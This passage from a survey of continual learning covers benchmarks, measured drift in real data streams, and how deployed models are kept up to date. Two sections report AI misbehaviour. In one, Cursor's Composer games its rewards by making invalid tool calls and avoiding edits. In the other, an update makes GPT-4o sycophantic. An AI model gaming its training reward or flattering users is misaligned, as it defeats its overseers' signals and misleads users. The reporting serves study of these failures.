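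Shared software can help explain why the benchmarks lasted but not how they began. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort, 2022) names three libraries, Continuum, Avalanche and Sequoia, which all appeared around 2021. A benchmark that loads with one line of code is an obvious default. Bagus and colleagues urge the libraries to promote more diverse benchmarks, so they evidently believe the software influences what researchers choose.

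### Long streams in neighbouring fields

Researchers elsewhere were already working with long, changing streams. In data-stream mining, Domingos and Hulten published a method in 2000 that grows a decision tree from a stream, reading each record once and keeping only summary counts. Researchers in that field usually score methods by their online accuracy, an approach they call "prequential" or "test-then-train" evaluation. One standard dataset contains about 45,000 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market between 1996 and 1998, and the task is to predict whether the price will be above or below its recent average. Researchers also generate artificial streams with changes at known points.

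These tests would have given deep continual learning longer streams without task boundaries. The most likely reason researchers did not adopt them is that the two fields had different aims. A data-stream method has to predict the next record correctly, so if a change in the market makes an old pattern misleading, the model should discard it. In Split MNIST, the correct label for an image never changes, so forgetting is always a mistake. Bagus and colleagues point out that the standard scenario excludes all cases where an item's correct label changes. Online accuracy would also have been a poor measure of the forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen discovered, because it reflects retention only when old material returns.

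The kind of data was probably another obstacle. The electricity records have only a few numerical columns, which decision trees handle well, whereas deep learning was most successful with images, sound and text. Researchers may also have neglected earlier work. Mundt and colleagues argue that deep learning narrowed the field's attention to catastrophic forgetting, at the expense of lessons from older research. Their examples come from active learning, where a model selects which items are to be labelled, and from the detection of unfamiliar inputs. These examples support the general explanation but are not direct evidence about data-stream mining.

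The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) ran for much longer. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010. The program continuously extracted facts, such as the names of cities, from web pages and added those it rated as reliable to a database. It then used the database to improve its extraction methods. After 67 days it had collected more than 242,000 facts, of which an estimated 74% were correct, and it kept running for years.

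NELL would have been hard to turn into a benchmark. The web changes constantly, so another group could not rerun the program from the same starting point with a different method, and a fair comparison over several years of learning would take just as long to run. NELL's main difficulty was that early errors could lead to more errors, whereas deep continual learning set out to solve catastrophic forgetting. NELL kept its facts in an explicit database, where adding one fact does not damage the others. Mundt and colleagues note that older definitions of lifelong learning included a separate knowledge base of this kind. In a neural network, maintaining the knowledge base means managing what the network has learned internally, which is where catastrophic forgetting arises.

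### The early critics

Farquhar and Gal set out five conditions that a convincing test should normally meet:

- New tasks should resemble old ones closely enough to cause confident mistakes.
- All tasks should share the same outputs.
- The model should not know which task a test item comes from.
- The model should not be free to retrain on old tasks.
- There should be more than two tasks.

Permuted MNIST fails the first condition because the network's predictions on each new permutation start out uncertain. New situations in the real world tend to look confusingly similar to old ones, so a model is likely to make confident errors on them. Farquhar and Gal compare the permutations to randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover.

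Their own tests on Split MNIST showed the same pattern as van de Ven and colleagues' accuracies given earlier. The penalty methods did well only when each pair of digits had its own outputs, while replay did well either way. Replacing the digits with harder pictures of clothing hardly changed the results. Going through the whole sequence several times did not fix the penalty methods' weakness either, so recurrence alone was not enough in this case.

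The number of tasks also affected the comparison. After two tasks, a penalty method with a small store of old examples looked as good as generated replay, and the two differed clearly only later in the sequence. Farquhar and Gal cite a simple network that showed no catastrophic forgetting on two permuted tasks, although other researchers had found forgetting with longer sequences. A two-task result can therefore be misleading, even about sequences that are only modestly longer.

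Even so, Farquhar and Gal recommended Split MNIST with shared outputs as a basic test. They objected more to the rules of the common experiments than to the use of MNIST digits, and warned that moving to complex datasets before fixing those rules would do little to measure progress.

*GDumb*, by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), tested a deliberately simple method. It stores a limited sample of the data as they arrive, with the classes in equal proportions. When it needs to make predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on only that sample. The method does not build on earlier learning, yet it matched or beat many specialised methods in the settings they were designed for. A high score in those settings is therefore weak evidence that a method learns continually.

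Mundt and colleagues objected more broadly that the benchmarks assume a "closed world", in which every test item comes from the same distribution as the training data. A deployed system will eventually receive something it has never learned about, and neural networks often classify such items confidently and wrongly. Adding more tasks would not solve this problem if the test set still contained only familiar classes. In the same year, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) still listed as an open question which benchmark tasks capture how forgetting arises in practice.

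### The case for simple benchmarks

The defenders do not claim that the standard sequence resembles every real stream. Bagus and colleagues describe it as a convenient and rather controlled setting whose assumptions are justified in many applications. They see little value in ranking benchmarks by how "natural" they are and would prefer a range of tests, each designed to evaluate one thing. They also think an application should use the simplest version of the problem it can. For example, a company that knows when its data change gains nothing by withholding this information from the model.

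Lesort described a case that fits the standard sequence well, in which a company buys a trained classifier and wants to add some classes of its own, with little or no access to the original data. The model needs only a few updates, each with a clear beginning and end. Engineers can then test the finished model and deploy it without further learning, which Lesort considered safer than letting it change during use.

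Small experiments can also reveal mechanisms that would be hard to find in a large system. In *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, Bell and Lawrence (2021) studied two-layer networks much as a psychologist studies behaviour. They found that the slope of the new task's loss, calculated once before any training on that task, strongly predicted how much the network would forget. Making this measurement requires knowing where the new task begins.

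Similarity between tasks does not necessarily make a sequence easy, either. *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* compared the final error on many task sequences with two estimated properties, the total difficulty of the tasks and the differences between neighbouring tasks. Error rose strongly with difficulty for some of the leading methods. It had little or no relation to the differences between neighbours, and in some cases larger differences went with lower error. These experiments gave each task its own outputs and never repeated a task, so the results may not hold in other settings.

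The defence is weaker when researchers use a controlled test to choose a method for less controlled conditions. Bagus and colleagues explain how a method can exploit the standard sequence. If classes never return during training, a network learning its second task can safely stop predicting any class from the first, because none of them will be a correct answer until the final test. A method may depend on this regularity without its designers noticing. Bagus and colleagues also note that researchers often tune a method's settings after seeing its results on the whole sequence, which isn't possible for a deployed system.

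Elastic weight consolidation had done well on long sequences of permuted digits. On a sequence of just three robot tasks, however, Lesort could not find a workable value for λ, the setting that controls how strongly the method protects old learning. The network forgot the earlier tasks when λ was low and learned nothing new when it was high.

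## What has been measured about real data streams

How much a controlled test can mislead depends on how real streams differ from it. Eight properties matter here: length and volume, speed of change, whether the change is gradual or abrupt, recurrence, unevenness, late or missing labels, similarity between neighbouring items, and the system's influence on its own future data. The measurements vary widely in quality and come from different streams, mainly Wikidata and Wikipedia, web and news text, and logs of chatbot use.

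### A vocabulary for change

Researchers in data-stream mining call a change in the distribution "concept drift". Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define the concept at time $t$ as the joint distribution $P_t(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Drift occurs between times $t$ and $u$ if $P_t \neq P_u$. Given some distance $D$ between distributions, they define

$$\text{magnitude} = D(t,u), \qquad \text{duration} = u-t, \qquad \text{average rate} = \frac{\text{path length}}{u-t}.$$

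The path length is the sum of the distances covered in many small steps across the period, while the magnitude compares only the start and end. An online shop's sales may look the same in two successive Januaries, which makes the magnitude close to zero, but the path length is large because sales changed during the year.

In *class drift*, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the correct answers for some inputs change. For example, a change in tax law alters which taxpayers are compliant. Split MNIST contains no class drift. In *covariate drift*, $P(X)$ changes, as when a business starts to attract younger customers. If only $P(X)$ changes, the old answers remain correct, and a model should keep them.

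Other terms describe the timing of drift. A market crash is *abrupt* drift and a recession is *extended* drift, though the analyst must choose the cut-off between them. A *blip* is a brief change, such as a one-day sale, and a model that adapts to it may lose accuracy afterwards. *Recurring* drift returns to an earlier concept, and *cyclical* drift does so in a fixed order, like the seasons. In *probabilistic* drift, items come from an old and a new concept in shifting proportions. This is a case of the mixture van de Ven and colleagues use to describe streams.

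Drift is hard to measure with a single number. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) points out that common distance measures tend towards their maximum of 1 in high-dimensional data, because small differences accumulate across many dimensions. For text, measuring how much worse a model trained on data from one period does on data from another is often more informative.

### Length and volume

Wikidata, a free database of facts that people and automated programs edit, receives between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) processed its history from October 2012 to June 2025 and found 2.3 billion revisions of 121 million entries. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for language models, has been active since 2007 and releases new data monthly, according to *TiC-LM* (2025).

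Chatbot streams are larger still. By mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, who sent roughly 25 messages each per week on average.

An assistant that learned separately from each user would therefore see about 1,300 messages a year from the average user. So a real stream can last a year and still contain little more data than a single task in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated-digit sequence, which has 1,000 images per task.

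### How quickly facts change

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark built by comparing successive snapshots of Wikidata, which stores facts as triples such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). A program selects the triples that are new or different in the later snapshot, then discards some of them, including those with names in non-Roman characters, phrases longer than five words, or several possible answers. A language model turns the remaining triples into questions and answers, and a final filter removes faulty ones.

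The result is 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight steps. The daily rates below follow from the published dates and counts.

| Period in 2024 | Days | Pairs | Pairs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 February | 19 | 26,790 | 1,410 |
| 20 February to 1 March | 10 | 32,901 | 3,290 |
| 1 to 20 March | 19 | 54,802 | 2,884 |
| 20 March to 1 April | 12 | 43,554 | 3,630 |
| 1 April to 1 May | 30 | 121,754 | 4,058 |
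| 1 May to 1 June | 31 | 101,550 | 3,276 |
| 1 to 20 June | 19 | 69,251 | 3,645 |
| 20 June to 1 July | 11 | 55,433 | 5,039 |

April, May and June each had more than 100,000 pairs. The steps differ in length because Thede and colleagues had to use the snapshots that were available, but the number of pairs per day also varies, by a factor of 3.6.

Many of these changes to Wikidata do not reflect recent changes in the world. Only 10,409 of the pairs, about 2%, had usable dates. The dated pairs are concentrated on recent events, but many concern older facts. One benchmark question is about who supervised the doctoral studies of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. A model may have learned such a fact years before somebody added it to Wikidata.

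Cortés and colleagues note that edits can also correct errors, express editorial disagreements or be vandalism. At the rate they cite, Wikidata receives between about 430,000 and 1.6 million edits a day, so WikiBigEdit has roughly one question for every 130 to 470 edits. The difference is due partly to filtering and partly to the fact that comparing snapshots misses any edit undone before the next snapshot. In Webb and colleagues' terms, the snapshots measure magnitude, and the edit log is closer to path length.

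Estimates of how fast facts change also depend heavily on which facts researchers choose. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) tracked 11,157 facts across the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from DNA to Bitcoin. Later revisions superseded 68.2% of them, and the median lifetime was 99 days. But the "facts" included opening sentences and section summaries, so some of the turnover is probably just rewriting. By contrast, Cortés and colleagues found that 84% of Wikidata's eight million astronomical objects had never been updated.

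### How language changes

The best-known early measurement for language models comes from Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*. They trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model's training text ended in September 2017 and the other's included text from 2018 and 2019. They tested both models on articles from those two years. The outdated model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection. The gap widened over the two years.

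In the larger news collection, about 27% of the distinct words in each month, counting rare and common words equally, had never occurred in the training period. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 "emerging new words" that occurred at least 50 times in the test articles and had been absent or much rarer before. They included "Novichok" and "Ardern", the name of New Zealand's new prime minister. The outdated model's perplexity was about 110 on these words and 22 on all words. Perplexity on the new words fell from 695 at their first occurrence in an article to 76 at the second, when the first was still in the model's context. The model could therefore adapt to some changes without updating its weights.

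Lazaridou and colleagues then updated the outdated model's weights as it read the new articles in date order. On the smaller news collection, perplexity on the emerging words fell from 110 to 66, but overall perplexity barely changed, from 22.45 to 22.17. The updates also made the model worse on older text. Verwimp and colleagues summarise the trade-off as a 10% improvement on 2018 and 2019 against a 5% loss on all earlier years, which leaves the model worse off if every year counts equally. They attribute these figures to the larger news collection, but Lazaridou and colleagues' main results show an improvement of only 3% there and 9% on the scientific abstracts, so the exact size of the trade-off is uncertain. Counting every year equally also may not suit a news assistant, which probably gets more questions about this year than about 1985.

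Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, provide a much newer measurement, using three collections of web text that span 2013 to 2025 between them. The mix of topics, the parts of speech and the average meaning of documents all moved away from their 2013 values almost steadily. To see whether this affects models, they trained a separate model on each year's text and calculated

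$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$. Subtracting $L(t,t)$ allows for the fact that some years are harder to predict than others. The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and it was larger when a model had to predict later text than when it had to predict earlier text.

The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl expanded its coverage that year, so at least part of this jump came from how the data were collected. A learner has to cope with the jump whatever its cause, but the jump is weak evidence that the web itself changed abruptly.

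The drift in web text looks gradual overall, but yearly averages would hide most sudden changes, and individual subjects can change overnight. For example, "Novichok" became common in the news after a poisoning in 2018. Lazaridou and colleagues also found that their model became outdated faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Webb and colleagues use the term *subconcept drift* for a change in the right answers within only part of the input space.

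### How requests to AI systems change

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. More complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, lookups also fell, but information gathering halved. A trend on one service may therefore not hold on another.

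The shifts across the whole population were about three times as large as those within individual users' histories, and came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. The data stream would therefore drift considerably for an assistant that learns from all users, but stay fairly stable for one that learns from a single user.

The evidence is mixed on whether people's use becomes more diverse over time. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of users become more active over time, but people can send more messages without changing what they ask for. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined the complete histories of 300 people who donated their data and found that they used ChatGPT for increasingly diverse topics. Hicke and Tomlinson instead saw a small shift away from exploration, but they followed people for at most six months and could have missed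 slower diversification.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper, found that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of all ChatGPT use, according to its abstract as reposted on beSpacific. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that the topics of Australian users' conversations in WildChat also changed substantially over time.

The evidence on coding assistants covers a longer period but is less direct. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) tracked code comments from December 2022 to March 2026 in which developers mentioned using AI. Writing new code remained the most common use, but its share gradually declined while improving existing code became more prominent. Developers who mention AI in their comments may not be typical. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 95 engineers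 answered two questionnaires six months apart, and by the second their work had shifted modestly towards checking code.

### What comes back

How much a data stream appears to repeat depends on how it is divided into tasks. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, studied 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech university's internet provider, recorded at ten-minute intervals. They compared the distributions of the data in successive windows of 9, 30 and 44 days, and the nine-day windows gave a noisier and less regular pattern than the longer ones. They also point out that in a repeating wave, shifting the boundaries slightly can change which windows look like a return to earlier data.

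For chatbots, the evidence is about people's habits. Hicke and Tomlinson cite two related studies of WildChat by Zhu and colleagues, which found that people's opening messages become more alike over time and that how they phrase requests settles within the first three to five conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also follows WildChat users over time but excludes anyone with three or fewer sessions, so its findings describe fairly regular users.

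None of these studies measures how long a topic or fact is typically absent before it returns. Knowing this would help a designer decide how long a model needs to retain something it is not currently using.

### Uneven content

Cortés and colleagues examined 31 million Wikidata entries, after excluding astronomical objects, scholarly articles and entries with fewer than ten value changes. Even in this more active group, entries averaged 23 changes, and 73% had fewer. The entry for the novel *The Call of the Wild* had 14,302 revisions, and its list of editions had changed 22,238 times (one revision can contain several changes). A learner that treated every change as equally informative would train heavily on that list.

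Use of Bing Copilot is also heavily skewed, with many occasional users and a long tail of frequent ones. Frequent users brought more complex and professional tasks, so learning from a random sample of messages would favour their needs over the typical user's.

Real streams can also be repetitive. Three broad topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) examined 9,428 code changes proposed by five coding agents and found that people used the agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured tasks. Such streams may be less varied than TRACE, although a broad category can include many different tasks.

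### Late or missing labels

Most messages to a chatbot give no feedback on its previous answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted user messages in WildChat into five kinds. The first message of a conversation accounted for 27.1% and new requests for 40.4%. Users asked for another attempt with feedback in 26.5% of messages and without feedback in 4.8%, and they expressed approval in 1.25%.

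Complaints outnumber approvals by about 21 to 1. A system that learned only from explicit feedback would get feedback mostly on its failures, and a complaint may not include the right answer. When users give no feedback, it is also hard to tell whether the system completed their task. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge this for a sample of chatbot conversations, and the two agreed only 62% of the time.

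In coding, a useful signal can arrive later. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions, in which 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved version. Survival is an imperfect label, because a developer may delete good code after changing the plan. These studies do not report how long such signals usually take to arrive.

### Similarity of neighbouring items

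Within one person's stream, consecutive messages are often closely related. In the WildChat breakdown, the two kinds of repeated attempt make up 31% of messages. Opening messages make up 27%, which implies an average of 3.7 user messages per conversation, but this average probably excludes conversations with only one. Among Australian users, the topics with the longest conversations averaged only 3.13 turns, and translation averaged 1.35.

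If an operator pools everyone's messages in order of arrival, most of this similarity between neighbours disappears, because at 29,000 messages a second, adjacent messages usually come from unrelated people. Exceptions include the bursts of prompts with identical templates in WildChat, which led Hicke and Tomlinson to exclude the data from September 2024 onwards. Photograph streams can keep their local similarity even when pooled. In CLOC, neighbouring photographs share locations so often that a classifier can do well without using the images.

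### The system's influence on its own future data

AI systems now write some of the text that later systems train on. Thomas and colleagues ran an automatic detector on two of their web collections. The estimated share of AI-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Detectors make mistakes, but the frequency of words and phrases typical of AI writing, such as "delve", followed the same trend. Most of the other drift they measured began well before 2022, so AI-written text cannot explain all of it.

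Coding assistants change the code they later read. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of editing records from 800 developers and found that those who used AI wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that the model regularly tried to steer what came next in conversations.

These findings show that a model's predictions influence the data it later receives, but they do not measure how much this changes what a continually updated model would learn. Standard benchmarks exclude this influence. In Split MNIST, for example, the next image is the same whatever the model predicted for the last one.

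### One year of an assistant's stream

Suppose a company runs an assistant for 10,000 weekly users. The table below compares a year of its messages with Split CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes of equal size, divided into ten tasks.

| Property | Assistant | Basis for the assistant's figure | Ten-task benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 365 days | Assumed | No dates |
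| Volume | 13 million messages | 10,000 users (assumed), each sending 25 messages a week (United Nations University) | 50,000 images |
| Changes in outside facts | 1.2 million | Five-month total from Thede and colleagues, extended to a year | None |
| Gradual change in requests | Share of lookups falls 13 points in six months | Hicke and Tomlinson; assumed to apply here | None |
| Abrupt changes | 4 replacements of the underlying model | Assumed | 9 task boundaries |
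| Recurrence | 52 weekly cycles | Assumed | No class returns |
| Unevenness | Busiest tenth of users send half the messages | Assumed | 5,000 images in every task |
| Feedback | 3.5 million complaints, 160,000 approvals | Shares from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | A correct label for every image |
| Similar neighbours | 4.1 million repeated attempts | Same shares | Ten classes, shuffled within each task |
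| Influence on later data | The same 4.1 million, since each responds to an earlier answer | Same shares | None |

The feedback and repetition figures are probably too high. They seem to come only from conversations with several messages, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat does not represent typical users. The figure for outside facts covers all of Wikidata, most of which would never come up in one company's conversations.

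If each message takes up one kilobyte, the whole year's messages would take up about 13 gigabytes, so the company would not have to discard old messages for lack of storage.

The table has no row for the number of tasks, because the operator would have to choose it. Dividing the stream by month gives 12 tasks of about 1.1 million messages each, and dividing it by week gives 52.

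## How deployed systems are kept up to date

Retraining a model every week in effect divides its data stream into weekly tasks. Companies report retraining intervals ranging from a few minutes to several months.

### Advertising and recommendation

Advertising suits frequent updates because users supply the labels for free, and usually quickly, by clicking or not clicking on an advertisement. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model Google used for search advertisements, which made many billions of predictions a day and trained on each example only once. It was a logistic regression with billions of weights, one for each feature, such as a word in the query. A typical example has only a few hundred features, and an update changes only their weights. Training on searches for football boots therefore leaves most of the weights used for mortgage searches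 unchanged, which probably limits forgetting.

Each weight also has its own learning rate,

$$\eta_{t,i} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta + \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_{s,i}^2}},$$

where $g_{s,i}$ is the slope of the loss for weight $i$ on example $s$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The sum grows quickly for common features, so their weights settle down, while the weights of rare features keep moving in larger steps. Compared with a single rate for all weights, this reduced the error by 11.2%, and McMahan and colleagues consider even 1% a large reduction. Their error measure is 1 − AUC, where AUC is the probability that the model scores a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one.

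Google's engineers scored the model on each new example before training on it, which is also how online accuracy is measured. Click rates vary by country and hour, so they looked only at differences between models on the same data. They did not publish a figure for how much worse an outdated model performs.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports a test in which models were trained on one day of data and evaluated on each of the next six. Accuracy fell steadily, and the paper estimates that retraining daily instead of weekly would reduce the error by about 1%. Combining decision trees with logistic regression reduced it by over 3%, so the choice of model mattered more than daily retraining.

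*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance recommendation system that is updated much more often. One copy of the model trains continuously on what users do, while another makes the live recommendations. Every few minutes, the system sends the live copy only the entries that have changed, mainly those for particular users and items, because the full model is several terabytes and too large to copy each time. The weights shared by all users change more slowly, so the live copy receives them once a day.

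To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues took a week of public advertising data, trained a model on the first five days, and simulated updates over the other two. These are the average AUCs, in percent:

| Time between updates | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

The half-hourly updates reduce 1 − AUC by 1.8%, which would count as large at Google, even though the differences look tiny. Hourly updates achieve nearly all of that reduction.

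In a live test on a ByteDance advertising model, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues do not explain why the gain is so much larger than in the simulation. A 14% relative gain on an AUC of 79.4 would take it above 90, so the live comparison model was probably much weaker, or the percentages mean something else. The simulation is the safer guide to how much performance a model loses when it is a few hours old.

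To save memory, Monolith also deliberately forgets users and videos that have been inactive for long enough by deleting their entries. Liu and colleagues found that such old entries seldom contribute to the current model, though the system presumably has to learn about a user from scratch if they return after the cut-off.

### How accuracy decays after deployment

Advertising is a fast-moving business, so its models might age unusually quickly. For a broader picture, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, paired 32 datasets with four standard types of model and simulated thousands of deployments for each pair. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date $t_0$ and tested it $dT$ days later. They then compared its mean squared error with the error at the time of training:

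$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}.$$

"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" reports degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. In some pairs, the error grew gradually, while in others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. On one weather dataset, a small neural network did well for about a year before failing, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years.

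The 91% figure is less general than it sounds because 15 of the 32 datasets are about flight delays, 11 are about share prices, and the models are much smaller than modern language models. Vela and colleagues also don't say how large an increase in error counts as degradation.

Vela and colleagues argue that model ageing is separate from drift because it occurred in data without abrupt changes. But a fixed model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes, which is drift by Webb and colleagues' definition. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with sudden jumps in the quantity to be predicted, but how that quantity depends on the inputs could still have changed. A more cautious conclusion is that drift too subtle to notice in a graph can severely degrade one model but not another.

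Inputs can also shift without making a model worse. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 features had clearly shifted by the second half of the data, yet fraud detection did not consistently get worse. An operator who retrained whenever the inputs changed would have wasted much of the effort.

Some models become outdated within hours. *Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference* (2026) tracks models that predict airflow in a field from recent sensor readings. For one type of model, training on 48 hours of history gave the best predictions once the model was more than six hours old. But training on a longer history takes more time, so the operator cannot replace the model as often.

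### Deciding when to retrain

Dasari ran 3,933 simulations to compare policies for when to retrain a model. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took effect after a delay, during which the old one kept making predictions. One policy retrained on a fixed schedule, another when the error rate was high, and a third when a statistical test detected a change in the error rate.

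When the model was frozen between retrainings, retraining on a fixed schedule worked best under both abrupt and gradual drift. On artificial data, it beat the other policies by 8.6 percentage points after an abrupt change and by 9.8 to 16.0 points after a gradual one. The error-rate policy used most of its retraining budget responding to noise before the real change came, and the statistical test often missed gradual change. Waiting for signs of trouble worked better than the fixed schedule only when old conditions kept returning.

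When the model also made a small update after every example, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a meaningful difference, and never retraining did about as well as any other policy. The result applies better to advertising than to most other uses, because Dasari used a linear model and gave it the correct label immediately after each prediction. The real datasets were also selected for having changes that reduced accuracy, so they probably overstate how often retraining is necessary.

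Some advertising and trading systems update almost continuously. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that their operators have to choose how much to learn from each observation, rather than when to retrain.

### Language models

Language models usually change in larger and less frequent steps. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, the company took a pretrained model, trained it on examples of good responses, and then used reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more likely. In a benchmark sequence, by contrast, training on each task starts from the weights learned on the previous one. If OpenAI returns to the pretrained model each time, as its description suggests, damage from one update does not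 carry over to the next.

Between versions, an operator can change what the model has in its context. With retrieval, the system looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question, so a model with months-old weights can discuss yesterday's news. Stored memories add notes from a user's earlier conversations to later ones. Both make it possible to correct or delete a single item without changing the weights. Editing single facts in the weights is riskier because, as Verwimp and colleagues note, existing methods also damage correct knowledge.

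### Updating weights from user feedback

The best-documented cases of frequent weight updates to a deployed language model come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that each round of releasing a model and collecting feedback took 1.5 to 2 hours.

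A simplified version of their method gives the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making suggestions only when $p$ is above 25%. The training method needs feedback on the current model's own suggestions. Once the weights change, the old feedback describes a different model, so a larger archive would be a poor substitute for quick releases.

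The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain came mostly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful but isn't evidence that the model learned to write better code.

In March 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, they calculate rewards from billions of tokens (pieces of text) from user sessions, update all the weights, and test the new version for regressions before release. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%,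 and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. The training system originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

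Such rapid updates still seem unusual. GitHub says it has made "several major model updates" to a similar edit-prediction model since its launch, and Cursor's engineers write that most other providers release new models every few months.

All these figures come from companies describing their own products, and a company has little reason to publicise an update schedule that didn't help. The Tab post doesn't explain how the old and new models were compared. Monolith and Composer were tested live, but neither test separates the benefit of updating often from the benefit of having more feedback. Separating the two would require giving two models the same feedback, one in many small updates and the other in a single large one. The companies also don't publish how much their models forget.

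### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and soon found that it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also saw cases in which stored memories made the problem worse, but had no evidence that they did so generally.

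The model generally scored well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. In an earlier statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

An earlier desirable behaviour got worse after the update, and tests of other skills did not reveal it. This was not catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, because the cause was a badly balanced reward and not training on new data alone. But a benchmark that measures retention only on a fixed list of tasks would also miss a decline in behaviour that the list doesn't cover.

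### Which limits matter in practice

Academic tests usually limit how much old data a model may keep, as nearly all the papers in the 77-paper audit did. But computing often costs much more than storage. Verwimp and colleagues cite an estimate that storing the ImageNet photographs costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on them once costs $500, enough to pay for 63 years of storage. A method that matched the accuracy of periodic retraining with less computation would therefore be useful even if it kept every example.

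Memory still matters at Google and ByteDance, mainly because the models are so large, and a limit on stored examples does not account for the memory the models take up. Google's engineers used fewer bits for each weight, which cut the memory needed to store the weights by 75% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Feedback can take much longer to arrive than a benchmark label. Someone may buy a product several days after seeing it, so Monolith keeps the details of each recommendation on disk until it can match them with the user's response. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour, but its developers expect the wait to grow as it takes on longer tasks. A strict storage limit would discard examples before the system could learn from their labels.

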